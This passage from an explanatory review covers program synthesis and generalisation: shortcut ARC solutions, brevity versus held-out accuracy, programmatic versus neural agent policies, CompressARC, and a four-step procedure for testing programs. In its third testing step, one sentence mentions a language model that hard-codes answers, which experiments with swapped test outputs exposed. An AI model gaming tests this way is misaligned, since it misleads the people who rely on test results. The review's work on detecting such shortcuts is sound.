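Extra examples also exposed less obvious shortcuts. Mao (2025), in *Golfing ARC-AGI with a Evolutionary Agentic Loop*, describes the system of a team that finished 19th. A language model proposed programs, the system ran them, and the shortest correct ones went into later prompts. At first it solved about half the puzzles. Its prompts included older solutions from a public collection, some of which used shortcuts that passed the original examples but failed on the extra, generated ones. After Mao removed these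 solutions, the system solved about 360 puzzles. Some of the generated examples also departed slightly from the original pattern, so a failure did not always mean the older program was wrong.

A program's success on new examples also depends heavily on how the examples are generated. Moffitt tested programs from an earlier project, BARC, which covers 27% of the puzzles. The programs succeeded on all of ARC-GEN's examples, which stay close to the originals. Their success rate was 3.7% on examples from RE-ARC, a generator that varies colours, sizes and numbers of objects more freely. A claim that a program generalises means little unless it specifies the range of new inputs.

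### Comparing shorter and longer programs

The contest had no group of entrants who were free to write long programs, so it can't show whether brevity helps. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) contains a more direct test. Its search went on simplifying programs after it had found one that passed the training examples. The paper then checked which of these programs also worked on all the held-out tests, averaged over 18 tasks:

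| Programs that passed the training examples | Share that generalised perfectly |
|---|---|
| All those accepted during a run | 79.9% |
| The final, simplified program of each run | 84.3% |
| Programs from runs that reached the smallest size | 100% |

Simplification helped or made no difference on 17 of the 18 tasks and hurt on one. This is good evidence that brevity can help, because the comparison is between programs from the same run and task. Simplifying a single run gave a modest gain, reducing the share of final programs that failed from 20.1% to 15.7%. The perfect score in the last row requires many runs per task to identify the smallest size. With that much computation, choosing the program on a separate set of tests might work equally well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

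In programming by example, many programs fit the user's examples, so commercial systems rank the candidates, and length is only one factor they can consider. *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples* (2018) reports that the ranking in PROSE, Microsoft's framework for such tools, took significant manual work. With a ranking learned from data instead, PROSE chose a program that worked on new inputs in 48 of 73 tasks.

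Ranking the programs that fit a user's examples can make synthesis much more accurate. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2024) tested a system that inferred text patterns from examples people gave. The system found the intended pattern in 65.6% of cases when it treated all consistent patterns alike, and in 93.8% when it used a learned ranking. Like a ranking by length, the learned ranking stayed the same whatever examples the person gave. But it was not based on length, so the result doesn't show that synthesis should favour short programs.

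Shorter programs can also be systematically wrong. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) started with correct programs for reasoning tasks and edited them until they reproduced the answers people had given. Programs that reproduced wrong answers had 19.1% fewer lines than the originals. The editing method tends to shorten code, but programs edited to give correct answers were only 5.2% shorter. On a second set of tasks, the figures were 24.3% and 2.7%. The difference suggests that many human mistakes come from applying a simplified version of the correct rule.

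These shorter programs don't fit the correct examples, so a learner that requires a perfect fit would reject them. A learner that allows some errors in exchange for a shorter program might accept them, much as Boussif and colleagues' system returned an oversimplified formula from relativity. A preference for short programs helps most when there are enough varied examples to rule out simplified versions of the rule.

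### Programs that control an agent

A program can also be the policy that controls a robot or game character, choosing each action based on what the agent perceives. Researchers have often claimed that such programs cope with new situations better than neural networks do. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues presented LEAPS, a well-known system that writes programs for the Karel robot using only the reward for completing a task.

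LEAPS generates 50,000 random programs and uses 35,000 of them to train a network that turns each program into a list of numbers and back. Part of the training compares what the programs do, so that programs with similar behaviour get similar numbers. To solve a task, LEAPS samples many lists of numbers, converts them to programs, runs these and samples again around the lists whose programs did best. The reward has no length term, but the random programs had at most 44 tokens and 18 on average, which presumably steers the search towards short programs.

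Trivedi and colleagues took programs that LEAPS had written for grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells and ran them on grids of 100 × 100. In the stair-climbing and maze tasks, the programs kept their perfect scores, while the neural networks scored almost zero.

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a simpler network. A LEAPS program detects only whether there are obstacles and markers near the robot. The simpler network received the same inputs plus the robot's last action. The table shows average scores on the small grids, then on the large ones. A perfect score is 1.

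| Task | LEAPS | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with a memory | Simple network with last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.13, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Leave a maze | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.04 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Add to existing markers | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.01 | 0.63, 0.15 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Visit four corners | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.00 | 0.36, 0.37 | 1.00, 1.00 |
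| Collect all markers | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.02 | 0.59, 0.04 |

The simple network matched or beat LEAPS on every task and at both grid sizes. A robot that sees only the neighbouring cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size, whereas a network that sees the whole grid can learn details peculiar to small grids. The original comparison was also unfair to the whole-grid network because its input changes with the size of the grid, so Trivedi and colleagues had to retrain it on the large grids for the stairs and the maze. Its scores of zero there show that it couldn't learn the larger task, but they don't measure whether it could transfer what it had learned.

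Rajabpour and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about car racing. In earlier work by other researchers, a neural network drove the training track in 54 seconds and a program took 61, but on two new tracks the network crashed and the program didn't. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the program was safer because it was slower. When they halved the reward for speed, the networks took 77 seconds on the training track. Of the 13 networks that learned to finish it, 76% also finished one of the new tracks and 69% the other. But training was unreliable, and another 17 networks never learned to finish the training track.

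In the parking task, the car had to leave a space between two others, and the test spaces were tighter than those in training. On average, programs succeeded in 26% of training cases and 16% of test cases, while networks succeeded in 86% and 18%. Although the average network did slightly better in the tests, the best programs were more dependable, as two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases and none of the 15 networks did.

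Programs had a clear advantage over neural networks on a task that requires an algorithm. In a maze with few walls, a robot can't find its way by following a wall and has to keep track of where it has been. After 21 rounds of revision, a language model produced a program that used breadth-first search, a standard method that explores outwards from the start. The program scored perfectly on both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 grids, while networks with a memory averaged about 0.1 on both. This was a single run, and the language model had probably seen the algorithm many times in its training data. The program also assumes that the robot can jump between distant cells while it searches, so the comparison is only a proof of concept.

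These experiments compare programs with networks, not short programs with long ones. They suggest that much of the advantage credited to programs came from the inputs the programs received and how cautiously they acted. A designer can give a network the same inputs and make it act as cautiously.

### Description length without a written program

CompressARC, the method in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), applies the preference for short descriptions to a neural network. It trains a new 76,000-parameter network for each ARC puzzle, starting from random weights and using only that puzzle's grids, excluding the answer. Training minimises the description length of the puzzle, and the network fills in the missing grid as part of that description.

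*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces a search through programs with a standard training objective for compressing data, with a penalty on the network's complexity. Gradient descent can minimise this objective but can't directly shorten code. The method solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, at about 20 minutes each on one consumer graphics card, and 4% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

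For a puzzle with three examples, the Occam bound gives no information about any program, so these successes show that compression can work well without the theorem's guarantee. Since the network has seen no other puzzles, its knowledge must come from the puzzle and the network's design. The design treats symmetrical versions of a puzzle alike, which plays the same role as choosing a suitable programming language. However, the method produces a set of weights, so there is no code for a person to read.

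### What makes a short program readable

Golfed code is short but often hard to understand. Mao prints a 47-byte solution to a puzzle in which each cyan cell moves down one row and turns red. With its variables renamed, it reads:

`p=lambda a:[[c%3for c in b]for b in[a.pop()]+a]`

The call `a.pop()` removes the bottom row, and the program puts that row on top, which moves the other rows down. The colours are numbers, with 0 for black, 2 for red and 8 for cyan. The program replaces each number with its remainder after division by 3, so 8 becomes 2 and 0 stays 0.

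With a library, one could write

`recolour(shift_down(grid), cyan, red)`

A reader can guess what this program does without knowing how ARC numbers its colours. It is also short by DreamCoder's measure, at five units plus a share of the definitions.

The golfed version also depends on two coincidences in the contest's examples, which have no green cells and always have an empty bottom row. The program would turn a green cell (number 3) black, and any coloured cells in the bottom row would reappear at the top. It is correct on the contest's examples, but a reader who took it for the general rule would be mistaken.

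Very few studies have measured whether people understand such programs. Trivedi and colleagues asked people with a basic knowledge of programming to improve LEAPS programs for three tasks. Three edits raised the reward by 97.1% on average, and five raised it by 125%. This shows that people could find and fix faults. But the paper's acknowledgements name only three participants, and nobody edited longer programs or golfed ones for comparison. The programs must also have been poor to start with, because even perfect scores would be less than 97% above LEAPS's averages for these tasks.

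Other studies with people didn't directly test whether programs can be understood. Hernandez Cano and colleagues recorded which routines 60 people chose to save, but didn't test whether anyone could read another person's routines. Their participants completed 92% of the patterns in one experiment and 82% in the other. Kovačič and colleagues asked their judges only which refactorings they preferred. In the work on LILO, meaningful names helped a language model use a library, but it is unclear whether they would also help people.

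The remaining claims rest on inspection by researchers. Ellis and colleagues judged which of DreamCoder's routines made sense. Trivedi and colleagues argue that people can more easily trust and challenge a program because they can read it, but they didn't measure trust. Rajabpour and colleagues call the programs in their comparison intuitively more interpretable than networks. That is plausible for a ten-line program with named perceptions, but much less so for the 92-byte solution to Task 48.

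### A procedure for testing a program

A builder who has a short program that passes its examples can test it in four steps.

1. Run held-out tests. Choose the program first and then draw the tests, ideally from a generator. The program's length no longer matters, and the Occam bound shrinks to ln(1/δ)/n. Passing 1,000 such tests guarantees an error rate below 0.5% with 99% confidence, compared with 6% for the 80-bit program that passed 1,000 training examples. If the tests serve to choose among 100 programs, the guarantee weakens to about 0.9%. A second generator with more varied inputs can reveal failures that the first one misses, as RE-ARC did. These tests are worthwhile even with a good training score, since fewer than half of the programs that passed the training tests with priority queue training also passed the held-out ones.

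2. Try larger inputs. Mao's team shortened a program for colouring enclosed areas from 320 bytes to 104. The short version first fills every black cell with yellow and then clears the ones that are open to the edge, using a fixed number of passes. Every four passes clear one more layer, so after all 95 it has cleared about 24. ARC grids have at most 30 rows and columns, and the program passed every test in the contest. On an empty grid of 100 × 100, it would wrongly leave the centre yellow. For programs with loops, it is best to go well beyond the largest training input and to include empty and one-item inputs.

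3. Look for stored answers. Long constants are one sign, especially if they hold about as many bits as the training answers do. The seed for Task 48 has 39 characters of seven bits each, or 273 bits, for 270 one-bit answers. A more general check is to shuffle the answers among the training inputs and run the learner again. If it finds a program of about the same length, then the original program's brevity is no evidence that it contains a rule. The method that lydxn used would pass 270 shuffled answers just as easily. Changing the training examples' answers can also reveal a language model that hard-codes, as the experiments with swapped test outputs did.

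4. Ask a reader to predict outputs. Give people who didn't build the system the program and some new inputs, and have them write down each output before anyone runs the code. Include inputs on which a likely shortcut and the intended rule give different results, such as a grid with a green cell for the 47-byte program. A second group should see only the training examples, because people can often guess the rule without reading any code. A third group can read the same program with meaningless names. The program has helped its readers only if they predict better than the group without it, and the group with meaningless names shows how much of that help came from the names.
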